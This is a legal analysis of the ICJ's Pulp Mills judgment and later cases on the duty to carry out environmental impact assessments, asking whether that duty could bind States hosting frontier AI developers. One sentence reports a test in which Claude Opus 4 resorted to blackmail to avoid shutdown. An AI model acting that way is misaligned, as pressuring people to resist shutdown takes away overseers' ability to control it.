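# State discretion over the content of impact assessments after Pulp Mills, and what it means for AI

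## The river dispute, the duty to assess, and its possible reach to AI

An environmental impact assessment (EIA) is a study, done before a project begins, of the harm the project may cause and ways to avoid it. Governments commonly require one before they license a dam, a mine or a factory. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between States, held that international law also requires a State to assess an industrial project that may cause significant harm across a border. The Court left the content of the assessment to that State's own law.

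The case was about paper pulp, but some lawyers now ask whether the same body of law binds the few States that host developers of frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability). A failure or misuse of such a model could do harm far from where a company trained it. If the law does bind these States, the freedom the Court left to States matters a good deal, because a host State might try to discharge its duty with a cursory study or one that the developer wrote in its own interest.

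### The dispute

The River Uruguay forms part of the border between Argentina and Uruguay. In 1975 the two countries concluded the Statute of the River Uruguay, a treaty on the use of the river, which set up a joint commission known by its Spanish acronym, CARU. A country planning works that could affect the water had to inform CARU first. CARU then had 30 days to decide whether the plan might cause significant damage to the other country. If CARU decided that it might, or could not decide, the planning country had to notify its neighbour, which had 180 days to respond. If the neighbour objected, the two countries had a further 180 days to negotiate, after which either could go to the Court.

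Uruguay authorised two mills near Fray Bentos without following these steps. The Spanish company ENCE received its initial environmental authorisation in October 2003, and the Finnish company Botnia received one in February 2005. CARU had twice asked for ENCE's assessment and got only a summary written for the public. Uruguay sent CARU nothing about Botnia's mill. Argentina sued in May 2006. ENCE gave up its site that September, but Botnia kept building, and its mill began operating in November 2007 while the case was pending.

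Argentina complained that Uruguay had bypassed the treaty's procedure and that the mill was polluting the river. By thirteen votes to one, the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations by failing to inform CARU and by giving Argentina the assessments only after issuing the authorisations. Uruguay argued that the companies had briefed CARU themselves, but the Court held that this could not replace the information Uruguay owed. By eleven votes to three, the Court found no breach of the substantive obligations, because the evidence did not show that Uruguay had been careless or that the mill's effluent had harmed the river. The Court declared that Uruguay had acted wrongfully but did not order the compensation or the dismantling of the mill that Argentina had requested, and the mill kept running.

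### The rules behind the judgment

The Court read the 1975 treaty against the background of customary international law, the rules that bind all States because States generally follow them and accept them as law. One of these is the no-harm rule, which requires a State to prevent activities under its control from causing significant harm to other States. The Court traced it to the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, which arose when British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The Court held in that case that a State must not knowingly let its territory "be used for acts contrary to the rights of other States". In 2010 the Court restated the rule for the environment, saying that a State must use all the means at its disposal to keep activities on its territory from significantly damaging another State's environment.

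The Court held that Uruguay owed due diligence, a duty of conduct that requires reasonable effort in making, applying and enforcing rules. Argentina had argued that the treaty obliged Uruguay to achieve a result, an unpolluted river. Under due diligence, a State must adopt suitable rules, enforce them vigilantly, and supervise operators, including private companies, for instance by monitoring what they do. A State that takes this care is therefore not in breach even if harm crosses the border. A State can also breach a procedural duty when nobody has shown any harm, as Uruguay did.

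The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that drafts and codifies international law, spent years considering how much care States must take to prevent transboundary harm. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, reviews that work, which he led as the Commission's Special Rapporteur. The proposed criteria ranged from "good government" to a level of vigilance that varies with a country's development, though even a poor State needs a working legal system, adequate resources and some means of monitoring hazardous activities. The States that host frontier AI developers could hardly cite poverty as a reason for taking less care.

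The International Court of Justice held that a State planning works liable to affect the river has not been diligent if it does not assess their effects in an environmental impact assessment (EIA). The Court also went beyond the treaty, holding that assessment had "gained so much acceptance among States" that general international law may now require it wherever a proposed industrial activity risks a significant adverse impact across a border, in particular on a shared resource. This second holding is why the case matters outside the River Uruguay. Neither party contested the need for an assessment, but they disagreed about what it had to contain, and the Court deferred to domestic law on that question.

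The State owes the duty to assess, but the company normally writes the study and the State reviews it. ENCE's promoters submitted theirs to Uruguay's environment agency in July 2002. By Uruguay's account, the agency asked both companies for additional information and recommended authorisation only once it was satisfied. It also held public hearings in Fray Bentos and attached conditions. Pemmaraju describes the same arrangement in general terms, with the State requiring the operator to produce an assessment as part of its permit application. The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for lending to private firms, helped to finance Botnia's mill and commissioned an additional assessment from a consultancy, EcoMetrix. It did so out of caution as a lender, and the Court did not make such an assessment a condition of diligence.

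### The case for extending the duty to AI

No court has applied the duty to AI. One arguably could, partly because the rule has become more general. In 2010 the Court referred to "industrial activity"; in 2015, in litigation between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, it extended the principle to any proposed activity that risks a significant adverse impact across a border. Frontier models are trained in data centres that some State can inspect, license or shut down. The developer is a private operator under that State's control, as Botnia was under Uruguay's.

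The drafting history also supports a wider reach. When the Commission took up the subject in 1978, it was considering lawful but dangerous activities in general, and its early examples included space flight and nuclear power. Pemmaraju quotes the Commission's first Special Rapporteur on the topic, Robert Quentin-Baxter, who surveyed a confusing mass of State practice in 1983 and found one constant: a State must, if it can, contain dangers that arise on its territory or elsewhere under its control, for the sake of other States. That duty is not limited to river or air pollution.

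Some writers on AI already take this view. According to Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, international law "arguably" obliges States to exercise care when they allow AI agents (systems that pursue goals and act through other software without constant human oversight) to be developed and deployed on their territory. On this reading, the duty covers harm to foreign companies, individuals and governments, whether an agent malfunctions or somebody misuses it. The "arguably" is fair, since the article has no decided case on AI to cite.

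Foreseeability is harder, because a State can take care only against dangers that it knows of or could discover. The Commission argued over this after the gas disaster at Bhopal, India, in a chemical plant controlled by the American company Union Carbide. Developing countries objected to being held responsible for risks that only a foreign multinational understood. As Pemmaraju recounts, a 1989 draft would have bound a State only if it "knew or had means of knowing" of the dangerous activity, and a later version presumed that knowledge unless there was evidence to the contrary, which did not satisfy the objectors. A government that hosts a frontier AI developer is in a somewhat similar position, because the company understands the model far better than any regulator does.

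But it has better means of knowing than India had, since developers publish some of what they find. Just Security cites Anthropic's own report that its model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in a test to avoid being shut down. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that cross-border harm is built into AI supply chains and is likely to become more frequent and severe. If that is right, the general type of harm is foreseeable even where the particular accident is not. Just Security also raises the objection that States usually answer only for foreseeable harm, while agents may act unpredictably. That objection seems stronger against liability after an accident than against a duty to investigate beforehand, because the purpose of an assessment is to find out what might go wrong.

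### The case against

Customary law develops from State practice, and the practice that made environmental impact assessment a general duty concerned projects that threaten the environment. It is hard to point to a comparable practice of States assessing AI models to protect their neighbours because they believe the law requires it. *Corfu Channel* partly answers this difficulty, because it concerned ships damaged by mines and so shows that the no-harm rule has never been purely environmental. But the Court did not require Albania to carry out an impact assessment in that 1949 judgment. The case therefore supports a general duty of care over AI more readily than a duty to carry out a particular kind of study.

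A second difficulty is that the Commission's own text covers only activities that cause harm "through their physical consequences". The phrase appeared in the complete draft that the United Nations published in 1996, in the 1998 draft, and in Article 1 of the final articles on prevention (International Law Commission, 2001). It would probably exclude mass disinformation, fraud or a market panic caused by AI. An attack that wrecks a power grid, or an epidemic that someone started with a model's help, does physical damage, but through software or another person's decision rather than as effluent running downstream. It is unclear whether "physical consequences" includes harm caused in this way.

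The physical limit is open to challenge. It defines the scope of the 2001 articles, but customary law need not have the same scope, and the articles are not a treaty in force; the General Assembly only took note of them. The preamble to the *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) also starts from a broader idea, that States' freedom to permit activities on their territory "is not unlimited". Governments can still use the articles in their defence, as Uruguay did before the International Court of Justice when it argued that it had to assess potential harm to people, property and the environment in other States but did not need to consider "remote or purely speculative risks". A State defending its AI industry would very likely cite the same words, along with the physical limit.

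### Another route: precaution and the right to life

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, respond directly to the charge of speculation. They argue that States already have an international obligation to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They base this obligation on the precautionary principle, not on *Pulp Mills*. The Rio Declaration of 1992 formulated the principle for the environment: where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They hold that the principle has since spread to public health, chemicals and biotechnology and is now a general principle of international law. They also rely on a 2011 opinion of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which made precaution part of due diligence wherever there are "plausible indications of potential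 risks". To show that the risk from AI is plausible, they cite, among other evidence, a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

The precautionary principle can be applied through the right to life. Human rights law forbids States to take life arbitrarily and obliges them to protect people's lives from others. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, extends that protection to reasonably foreseeable threats, even if nobody dies. In a case against Australia, it considered sea-level rise ten to fifteen years ahead. Drawing on the European Court of Human Rights, Druzin and colleagues say the duty requires the State to keep assessing the risks of a dangerous activity and to regulate its licensing, operation and supervision. Human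 rights law does not bind AI companies directly, so the State has to regulate them. Relying on the right to life also has a practical advantage, because tribunals with jurisdiction over human rights complaints already exist, whereas there might be no court to hear a claim based on precaution alone.

The weakest part of Druzin and colleagues' argument is the status of precaution outside environmental law, and they report the contrary authority themselves. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle, and the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst confines it to the environment. Druzin and colleagues also want developers to have to prove that their products are safe, but they concede that this reading of precaution lacks sufficient international support. They cite *Pulp Mills* on this point, but the Court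 held in that case that a precautionary approach does not reverse the burden of proof. They also write that, as of 2025, the human rights system had "yet to grapple" with AI as an existential risk.

Even so, they reach a conclusion close to the Court's, that a State must have a private company's dangerous activity assessed and supervised, and they too leave open the form of regulation. A duty to assess frontier models is therefore arguable but not established, and the argument is stronger for physical harm than for any other kind. The following sections assume that the duty applies and examine what it would require of a host State.

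## What the Court left to each State, and on what conditions

In paragraph 203 of its judgment, the International Court of Justice set out each country's view of what an assessment had to contain. Argentina argued that international law and practice required an assessment to cover all potential impacts, and that Uruguay had authorised the mill without a full assessment, relying on studies that left some impacts out. As the standard, Argentina cited the 1991 Espoo Convention, a United Nations Economic Commission for Europe treaty on transboundary assessment, and the 1987 Goals and Principles of Environmental Impact Assessment, guidelines adopted by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP).

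Uruguay replied that international law sets no conditions on the content of an assessment, because preparing one is a national procedure, at least where the project is not shared by several States. It allowed one exception, that the assessment must cover possible harm to other States.

### Why the Court referred the question to domestic law

In paragraph 205, the Court concluded that each State determines the specific content of an assessment "in its domestic legislation or in the authorization process for the project". Lawyers call this kind of reference from international law to domestic law a renvoi. The Court gave three reasons. First, neither the 1975 Statute nor general international law specifies what an assessment must contain. Second, Argentina and Uruguay had not joined the Espoo Convention. Third, the UNEP Principles do not bind States, although Article 41(a) of the 1975 Statute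 required each country to take them into account when it wrote its own rules. The Court added that the Principles provide only that the level of detail should be proportionate to a project's likely environmental significance, and do not indicate any minimum components.

These reasons are not equally strong. A treaty cannot bind a State that never joined it, so the Court was plainly right that Espoo did not apply as a treaty. But some of Espoo's requirements could still have passed into customary law, and the Court gave no reasons for its statement about custom. In the paragraph before, the Court had treated the 1975 Statute as a text whose meaning could evolve with State practice, and so found in it a duty that does not appear in its wording. Yet it did not ask whether the same practice had a common core, for instance whether States that require assessments also generally require a discussion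 of alternatives. Perhaps the practice was too varied, but the judgment contains no survey that would settle the point.

The wording of the renvoi lets a State fix the content in a single permit, without a general statute, but seems to presuppose that the State fixes it somewhere. A government that has no rules on assessment and no authorisation procedure, and accepts whatever study a company writes, has arguably not used the discretion. That would matter for an AI model in a State that does not license models, though it hardly mattered for a pulp mill, which needed a permit.

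Domestic law governs the content of an impact assessment, but it cannot override a State's other obligations. McIntyre (2011), in *The World Court's Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law*, discusses the Court's treatment of the permits that Uruguay issued before notifying Argentina. The Court found that Uruguay had put its own legislation ahead of the treaty, and recalled that a State may not invoke internal law to justify breaking a treaty.

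### The five conditions

Paragraph 205 also limits the freedom it grants. When a State decides what an assessment must contain, it must have regard to the nature and magnitude of the project, its likely adverse impact on the environment, and the need for due diligence in conducting the assessment. The assessment must come before the project goes ahead. Once operations start, monitoring must continue, where necessary for the whole life of the project. The Court said little more about these five conditions, so their effect must partly be inferred.

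The requirement to consider a project's nature and magnitude should rule out using one standard form for every project. According to Payne (2010), in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, Botnia's pulp mill was one of the largest in the world, and a questionnaire suitable for a sawmill would have been inadequate for it.

The condition that a State have regard to the likely impact governs what the study covers. A study that dealt thoroughly with a pulp mill's noise and traffic but ignored its effluent would presumably fail. A study limited to effects on the host State's own side of the border should also fail, since the duty arises from a cross-border risk. The condition is less useful against improbable harm. The Court wrote of "likely" impact, and it neither accepted nor rejected Uruguay's argument that a State may ignore remote or speculative risks. A State could rely on the word "likely"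 to leave out a catastrophe it considered improbable, however severe.

"Having regard to" something is also a soft requirement. A government that had considered the size of a project and then approved a ten-page study could say it had complied. Due diligence is harder to evade, because a court can judge the State's conduct by that standard whatever the State's own law says. It applies to how the State has the assessment done, so it could exclude outdated or invented data, a conclusion fixed in advance, or an agency that approves the assessment without reading it. The Court evidently thought it could review this, since it went on to ask whether Uruguay had "failed to exercise due diligence in conducting the environmental impact assessment".

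The timing condition excludes a study written to justify a plant already in operation. It is less clear whether it excludes a study done after the permit but before construction, because the Court said only "prior to the implementation of a project". Under the 1975 Statute, the planning State had to send the assessment to its neighbour before deciding whether the plan was environmentally viable, but this stricter rule came from the treaty's notification procedure. The looser wording would be hard to apply to AI, because a company trains a model, tests it, often uses it internally and then releases it, and a State could argue that implementation begins at any of these steps. If it begins only at release, the assessment might come too late for harm that arises during training or internal use.

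Because the Court requires continuous monitoring, a State cannot meet its duty with a single study done beforehand. In the River Uruguay case, Uruguay's environment agency sampled the water at sixteen sites, Botnia at four, and an Argentine scientific team at ten. Paragraph 205 does not specify who must do this work in other cases, and "where necessary" leaves the State some room to stop. AI developers keep altering their products after release, so monitoring may demand more of them than the original study did.

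### The eight items the Court passed over

The Court's remark that the UNEP Principles indicate no minimum components is hard to square with their text. A working group of government experts produced that text in Geneva in January 1987, as UNEP's *Rapport du Groupe de travail sur sa deuxième session* (1987) shows, so it did not come from campaigners or academics. The passage that the Court quoted, on proportionate detail, is Principle 5. Immediately above it in UNEP's *Goals and Principles of Environmental Impact Assessment* (1987) stands Principle 4, which begins "An EIA should include, at a minimum" and lists eight items:

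- a description of the proposed activity;
- a description of the environment that it may affect, with the information needed to assess the effects;
- a description of practical alternatives, "as appropriate";
- an assessment of the likely or potential impacts of the activity and its alternatives, including indirect, cumulative and long-term effects;
- the measures available to reduce the harm, and an assessment of those measures;
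- an indication of gaps in knowledge and of uncertainties;
- an indication of whether the activity or its alternatives are likely to affect another State or areas beyond national jurisdiction;
- a brief summary in non-technical language.

The judges knew of this list. In paragraph 210, five paragraphs after the remark, they answered Argentina by quoting the item on alternatives as something that an assessment should include "at a minimum". As they stand, the two paragraphs contradict each other, because the earlier one says that the Principles gave no "indication" of minimum components, and a list of headings is surely an indication. Two narrower readings of the earlier paragraph are possible, though neither fits that word well. The Court may have meant that the list supplies headings without saying how much must stand under each, since a description of alternatives "as appropriate" could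 fill a paragraph or a volume. Or it may have meant that there was no binding minimum, because the Principles say "should".

The mistake probably did not change the result. Without it, the Principles would still have been guidance, and the Court could still have left the content of assessments to each State. But the mistake left the Court without a convenient checklist. Uruguay had to take the Principles into account, so the Court could have gone through the eight items and asked, for example, whether Botnia's study admitted its uncertainties or dealt with cumulative effects. In its section on the assessment, the Court considered only the item on alternatives, which Argentina had raised, and the separate question of public consultation.

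An assessor applying Principle 4 would catch many thin studies, because a missing heading is obvious. The principle would help much less against a slanted study, because a company can fill in all eight headings in its own favour. Principle 6 addresses slant more directly, since it says the information should be examined impartially before the decision, but it does not specify who should examine it.

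### How the Court reviewed Botnia's assessment

The Court applied these conditions gently. Argentina's main objection was that the assessment contained no analysis of alternative sites. Argentina considered Fray Bentos a bad place for a pulp mill because sediment and nutrients build up in the river there, the current sometimes reverses, and the largest settlement on the river is close by. Uruguay answered that the river's large volume of water would dilute the effluent, and that the site had a local workforce and good access for ships. It also argued that international guidelines required a comparison of sites only where circumstances made one necessary, and that it had made one in any case.

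The Court was "not convinced" that Uruguay had authorised the Fray Bentos site without comparing it with others, but the evidence of a comparison was slender. The Court observed that Uruguay had "repeatedly indicated" that it had considered other sites, and it cited the final version, from September 2006, of an additional study that EcoMetrix had prepared for the International Finance Corporation. According to the Court, this study showed that Botnia had evaluated four places in 2003 and ruled out all but Fray Bentos. Botnia rejected La Paloma because it had too little fresh water and was important to birds, and Nueva Palmira because homes, recreation areas and cultural sites were nearby. It rejected Paso de los Toros because the river ran too low in the dry season, other users might need the water, and there was too little infrastructure.

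Vinuesa (2010), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge ad hoc Vinuesa*, thought that this should not have satisfied the Court. The final study appeared more than a year and a half after Uruguay had authorised the mill, and after Argentina had sued. It covered the comparison of sites in a single page, which gave logistics a key role and called environmental aspects important too, without saying what they were. It contained no evidence of an impact assessment at the three rejected sites. Vinuesa also dates the comparison to 2004, and gives nearby tourist areas as Botnia's reason for rejecting La Paloma. Argentina had chosen him as judge ad hoc, which a State may do for one case when the Court has no judge of its nationality, so one would expect him to be critical. A 2006 study can also be accurate about what a company did in 2003. Still, anyone with the study can check his points about its date and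 contents, and the majority did not address them.

The Court said even less about the science. Botnia's assessment used a two-dimensional model of the river to predict where pollutants would go. Such a model does not represent how the current varies with depth. Argentina used a three-dimensional model, based on sonar measurements of the current's speed and direction at ten depths over about a year. EcoMetrix ran both kinds. The difference could matter in a stretch of river where, as both sides agreed, the flow often reverses and the water may stagnate. But the Court saw "no need to go into a detailed examination" of the models' validity.

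The Court based its reasoning on the mill's discharges and the water-quality standards set by CARU, the joint river commission. The Court said that CARU "must have taken into account" how much pollution the river could absorb, including near Fray Bentos, when it set those standards. Since nobody had established that the discharges exceeded them, the Court could not find a violation. It noted that neither side had argued that the standards were inadequate. Vinuesa objected that general standards for a river do not replace a study of a particular plant at a particular site, and that the Court itself had called CARU's standards incomplete.

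Vinuesa seems right about this. A mill's later compliance with the limits does not show that the earlier study was careful, since a poor assessment can precede a harmless project by luck. The Court's approach also depends on having results to examine, which it had in 2010 because the mill had been running for more than two years. The approach would offer little help to a State challenging an assessment in advance, and even less where the feared harm is rare but enormous, as it may be with a frontier model. Years without an accident would then be weak evidence of the assessment's quality.

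The Court again found no firm duty on consultation, and then found that Uruguay had done enough. Both countries accepted that an assessment should include consulting the people the project might affect. Argentina argued that international law imposed specific obligations, citing Espoo, the International Law Commission's 2001 articles and UNEP's Principles 7 and 8. Under the UNEP principles, the public should have a chance to comment and the authorities should allow time to consider the comments. The Court held that no legal obligation to consult arose from "the instruments invoked by Argentina". That holding covers only those instruments, although readers have often taken it to mean that no such duty exists anywhere in international law. Payne, for example, concluded that public consultation was not part of the obligation to carry out an assessment, and called the finding "somewhat surprising"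 given the emphasis modern treaties put on consultation.

The Court found that consultation "did indeed take place", citing several events. Argentine non-governmental organisations took part in meetings in December 2003 and May 2004. At a hearing in Fray Bentos in December 2004, residents from both countries submitted 138 documents with questions or concerns. Between June and November 2005, the Consensus Building Institute, a non-profit mediation group working for the International Finance Corporation, conducted more than 80 interviews on both sides of the river.

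The Court did not ask whether the consultation could have changed anything. Vinuesa called the interviews "meaningless" because they came after the authorisation of February 2005. That criticism does not apply to the earlier meetings or the hearing. For those, he relied on the International Finance Corporation's own ombudsperson, who had reported that the people consulted were presented with the mills as a fait accompli. If that report is accurate, a State can satisfy the Court by showing that it held meetings, even if nobody could still influence the decision.

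### Criticism of the ruling

Maljean-Dubois and Richard (2017), in *The International Court of Justice's Judgement of 20 April 2010*, complain that the Court went only part of the way, because it avoided the one question about assessment that the two countries disputed. They say the Court set only one requirement, that the impact study come before the project, and they call it "more than minimalistic", since a study done afterwards would not be an impact study at all. That seems a little unfair, because it gives no weight to due diligence and leaves out monitoring, which they describe elsewhere in the chapter. Their objection on consultation is better, because the Court's task is to apply international law, and it should have looked for the relevant rules even if Argentina had not cited them. They think it could have declared a duty to consult affected populations in cases of transboundary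 harm, and held that Uruguay should have studied other sites.

They also suspect that the Court chose its result first, to avoid disturbing the largest foreign investment Uruguay had ever received. They offer no direct evidence of this, and the limits of the Court's jurisdiction are a simpler explanation for its restraint. Suedi (2025), in *Environmental Disputes*, argues that litigation before the Court has not developed environmental law in a way that favours the victims of environmental damage, and the ruling on consultation is consistent with that argument.

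*Separate opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade* (2010) proposed a different source for the missing content. The judge voted with the majority on the evidence but regretted that it had overlooked general principles of law, which the Court's Statute lists as a source of international law alongside treaties and custom. He counted prevention and precaution, which both countries had invoked, among these principles. He wrote that precaution means reasonable assessment in the face of probable risks and scientific uncertainty, not over-regulation, and that it may take the form of "complete environmental impact assessments", further studies and careful risk analysis before a State issues an authorisation.

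This would have met the Court's difficulty that no binding instrument applied, because a general principle binds States without their signature. It also sets stricter timing, requiring the assessment before authorisation. But Cançado Trindade did not say what a "complete" assessment contains, so a court that followed him would still have had to turn to something like UNEP's eight items. He also warned that industrial interests often use their influence to obtain from science whatever serves their own purposes, including profits, and he doubted that European pulp companies in South America were an exception. The majority did not address this concern when it relied on Botnia's own study of sites.

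### The case for the Court

The Court had jurisdiction only over the 1975 Statute. McIntyre explains that this limited how far it could go into other treaties and customary rules, and if it had imposed Espoo's list on two countries that were not parties to Espoo, it would have been open to the accusation of making law. An open standard also suits a duty that covers very different activities. When the International Court of Justice returned to the subject in 2015, Judge Donoghue wrote separately that the need for an assessment, notification or consultation should depend on the underlying duty of due diligence. On that view, it is better to ask what a careful State would do than to apply a fixed list. The argument has some force for AI, because UNEP's items assume a project that affects a surrounding environment and would need a good deal of adaptation before anyone could use them to test a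 model for dangerous capabilities.

There is also evidence that Botnia's assessment was sound. *Environmental Impact Assessment as a Duty under International Law* (2010) quotes a monitoring report by EcoMetrix, which the International Finance Corporation published the day before the judgment. EcoMetrix concluded that the mill was performing to the "high environmental standards predicted" in the assessments. Payne was impressed by how closely the Court had examined the pollution data, and expected it to hold States to a high standard of diligence in future. But the Court was examining the state of the river after the mill had opened. Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma were not satisfied even with that examination, and wrote in the International Court of Justice's *Pulp Mills (Joint Diss. Op.)* (2010) that the Court had "clung to the habits" it traditionally followed in weighing evidence.

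The best defence of leaving the content to each State is that the Court relied on procedure, rather than a list of required contents, to make assessments complete. McIntyre quotes the Court's statement that a State must send the assessment to its neighbour so that the neighbour can help in "ensuring that the assessment is complete". An affected State has every reason to look for omissions, and if it has its own scientists, it may well find one that no checklist would reveal. If notification works, international law can leave the content open.

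Uruguay's breach of procedure meant that Argentina saw the assessments too late, but the Court treated that breach as separate from whether the assessment was adequate. Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma thought the two could not be separated so easily. They wrote that if Uruguay had followed the procedure, the result might have been "a more suitable site for the pulp mills".

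## How later courts and treaties have read the discretion

Within a year of *Pulp Mills*, a second tribunal had to work with a duty to assess environmental impacts that did not specify what an assessment must contain. The question concerned mining on the deep seabed, beyond the waters of any country. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a private company can explore for minerals there only if a State sponsors it and the International Seabed Authority approves its plans. The Authority asked what sponsoring States were obliged to do. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) replied in an advisory opinion, which carries legal weight but does not bind States.

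In ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the Chamber held that customary law requires an EIA, and it thought the International Court of Justice's reasoning could extend to harm in areas that belong to no State. It repeated the Court's view that general international law does not specify what an EIA must contain. The Court had left this to domestic law, but the Chamber looked to the rules of the International Seabed Authority. It found few indications of an assessment's content in the Law of the Sea Convention, but said that the Authority's regulations, and especially its technical commission's 2002 recommendations to mining companies, added "precision and specificity". The recommendations list activities that need a prior assessment and a monitoring programme. Under the regulations, companies and sponsoring States also help set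 up monitoring that compares an area affected by mining with one set aside for reference.

A State that sponsors a mining company is in much the same position as a State that hosts an AI developer. The company writes the assessment and submits it with its application, and the State must use appropriate means to ensure that it does. But the mining company applies to an international authority that has its own rules on assessment. AI developers have no such authority to apply to, so a court could not use its rules to specify what their assessments must contain, as the Chamber did for mining.

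### Nicaragua's dredging study

The International Court of Justice returned to the subject in December 2015, in two joined disputes over the San Juan River. The river belongs to Nicaragua, and the right bank of its lower stretch forms the border with Costa Rica. Nicaragua was dredging the lower river to improve navigation, and Costa Rica feared that this would take water from its own Colorado River and damage a protected wetland. Costa Rica had built a road near the bank, and Nicaragua complained that soil from the works was washing into the river. Each accused the other of failing to carry out an impact assessment.

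In *Construction of a Road in Costa Rica along the San Juan River* (2015), the International Court of Justice set out the steps in order. A State must first find out whether its project risks significant cross-border harm (screening). If it does, the State must carry out an EIA. If the EIA confirms the risk, the State must notify and consult the affected State where that is necessary to decide on preventive measures.

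In paragraph 104, the Court added one sentence about the content of an assessment, which it said should depend on "the specific circumstances of each case". It then quoted the *Pulp Mills* passage, including the reference to domestic legislation. A court can use the new sentence to check a State's choice, since a standard form that ignored an obvious local danger would not fit the circumstances. But the sentence still does not name any item that every assessment must contain.

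The Court then rejected Costa Rica's complaint about the dredging in a single paragraph. Costa Rica argued that Nicaragua's 2006 environmental study did not support its own conclusion about the Colorado River and had not looked at the wetland. Nicaragua replied that the study covered every possible cross-border effect. The Court described it as a study of the effects on Nicaragua's own environment, which also stated that the dredging would not significantly affect the Colorado's flow. Experts for both countries had later confirmed that statement. On all the evidence, the Court found that the programme planned in 2006 posed no risk of significant harm to the Colorado or the wetland, so Nicaragua did not have to carry out an EIA or notify or consult Costa Rica.

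So the Court never decided whether the 2006 study was good enough. If a project does not pass the risk threshold, international law sets no requirements for the contents of any study the State has made.

Dugard (2015), in *Separate opinion of Judge ad hoc Dugard*, reviewed the case file and disagreed with the Court. Costa Rica had appointed him, so some sympathy for its case is to be expected, but his points are specific. He wrote that Nicaragua's environment ministry had not asked for any study of cross-border effects in its terms of reference, and that the 2006 study mentioned only Nicaragua's own protected wetland. His account of the Colorado River is hard to reconcile with the Court's, because the Court said the study had made a finding about that river. The two accounts do not conflict on the Costa Rican wetland, because the Court did not claim that the study had covered it.

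Dugard also objected to the Court's use of hindsight. Nicaragua had scaled back the dredging after 2006, so the experts who testified in 2015 were largely judging a smaller project than Nicaragua had first planned. Costa Rica's main expert accepted that the reduced programme would probably do less damage, but warned of harm if Nicaragua expanded it to meet its original aim. In 2011, an advisory mission under the Ramsar Convention, the treaty on wetlands, had reported that dredging would alter the wetlands of both countries and that studies should come first. Nicaragua dismissed the report as an unfinalised draft.

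Dugard seems right that the plan of 2006 was the one to judge, because a State has to screen a project before starting it. The Court did make its finding about that plan, and judges who are satisfied that a project was harmless have little reason to fault a gap in the paperwork. But the result favours a State whose narrow study turns out to be correct by luck. A government that had examined only the domestic effects of an AI model could hope for the same treatment.

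### Costa Rica's road

Costa Rica did less well because it had no study from before the work began. Its road was nearly 160 kilometres long and followed the river for 108 kilometres. Costa Rica said it had made a preliminary assessment when it decided to build, and had concluded that a modest road would add little sediment to a river already full of it. The Court accepted that a preliminary assessment is one way to screen a project, but found no evidence that Costa Rica had made one. In *Pulp Mills*, the Court had been more willing to accept Uruguay's statements that it had considered other sites.

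The judges then assessed the risk themselves. About half of the riverside stretch lay within 100 metres of the bank, and in places the road came within 5 metres of it. Almost a quarter of the road was to cross land that had been forest. The Court also took into account hurricanes, tropical storms and earthquakes, any of which could send more soil into the water. *Pulp Mills* had left open whether a State may ignore remote dangers. The Court did not say how unlikely an event must be before a State can leave it out, but it plainly looked beyond what would happen in an ordinary year. Dugard inferred that risk is enough to trigger the duty, even if harm is not probable.

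Costa Rica next argued that if international law leaves the content of an assessment to domestic law, it also lets domestic law determine when an emergency removes the need for one. Costa Rica had declared an emergency after Nicaragua occupied a disputed piece of territory, and Costa Rican law exempted emergency works from assessment. The Court rejected this argument in paragraph 157 because the reference to domestic law concerns what an assessment contains and does not affect whether the State must carry one out.

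A parliament can decide what its officials must examine, but it cannot release the State from its international duty by exempting a project or a whole industry. This is the clearest limit the Court has put on the discretion since 2010. If the duty covers frontier models, the State would still have to assess them even if a statute said that they needed no assessment.

The Court did not decide whether international law has an emergency exemption of its own, because Costa Rica had not shown an emergency that justified building immediately. The works would take several years. The road gave access to only part of the area that Costa Rica said it might have to evacuate, and there was no proof of an imminent military confrontation in the regions it crossed. The government issued its emergency decree on 21 February 2011, after construction had started. A State that skipped an assessment of an AI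 model because a rival was advancing quickly would face similar questions about how imminent the danger was and whether haste would have helped.

Finally, Costa Rica relied on studies it made later: a management plan in April 2012, an "Environmental Diagnostic Assessment" in November 2013 and a follow-up in January 2015. These described the damage that construction had already done and suggested remedies. The Court held that they did not count because they came after the fact and did not evaluate the risk of future harm. It explained that an assessment must come first so that the design and execution of the project can minimize the risk. This reason is more useful than the timing rule itself when it is unclear when a project begins, as with an AI model. A developer settles much of a model's design before and during training, so a study made just before release comes too late to influence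 those choices.

Grant, Kent and Trinidad (2022) observe that tribunals in other disputes have treated late production or delivery of an assessment as a factor in deciding whether a State is responsible for damage, although scholars have paid little attention to timing. In Costa Rica's case, the Court declared that the State had broken its duty but ordered nothing more. Nicaragua had not proved significant harm, since the experts estimated that the road supplied at most 2 per cent of the river's sediment. The Court also noted that Costa Rica must assess any further works that carry a risk.

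### Three judges on the role of domestic law

The judges in the San Juan cases disagreed about how much of the renvoi to domestic law remained. In her separate opinion, Donoghue (2015) wrote that none did. She read paragraph 104 as making clear that the circumstances of the case determine an assessment's content. In her view, States may conduct assessments in different ways, provided that they exercise due diligence in preventing harm.

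Donoghue also thought that the Court had "wisely declined" in 2010 to lay down detailed rules. She thought judges should apply the general duty of diligence unless there is evidence that States already follow such rules as law. The parties to a case may not supply that evidence. In the San Juan cases, each State accused the other of breaking the same rules on notification, so neither had any reason to point to practice that contradicted those rules. The Court also can't easily survey State practice itself. To learn the federal law of the United States alone, she noted, the judges would have to study legislation, extensive regulations, court decisions and statements from several parts of the executive branch.

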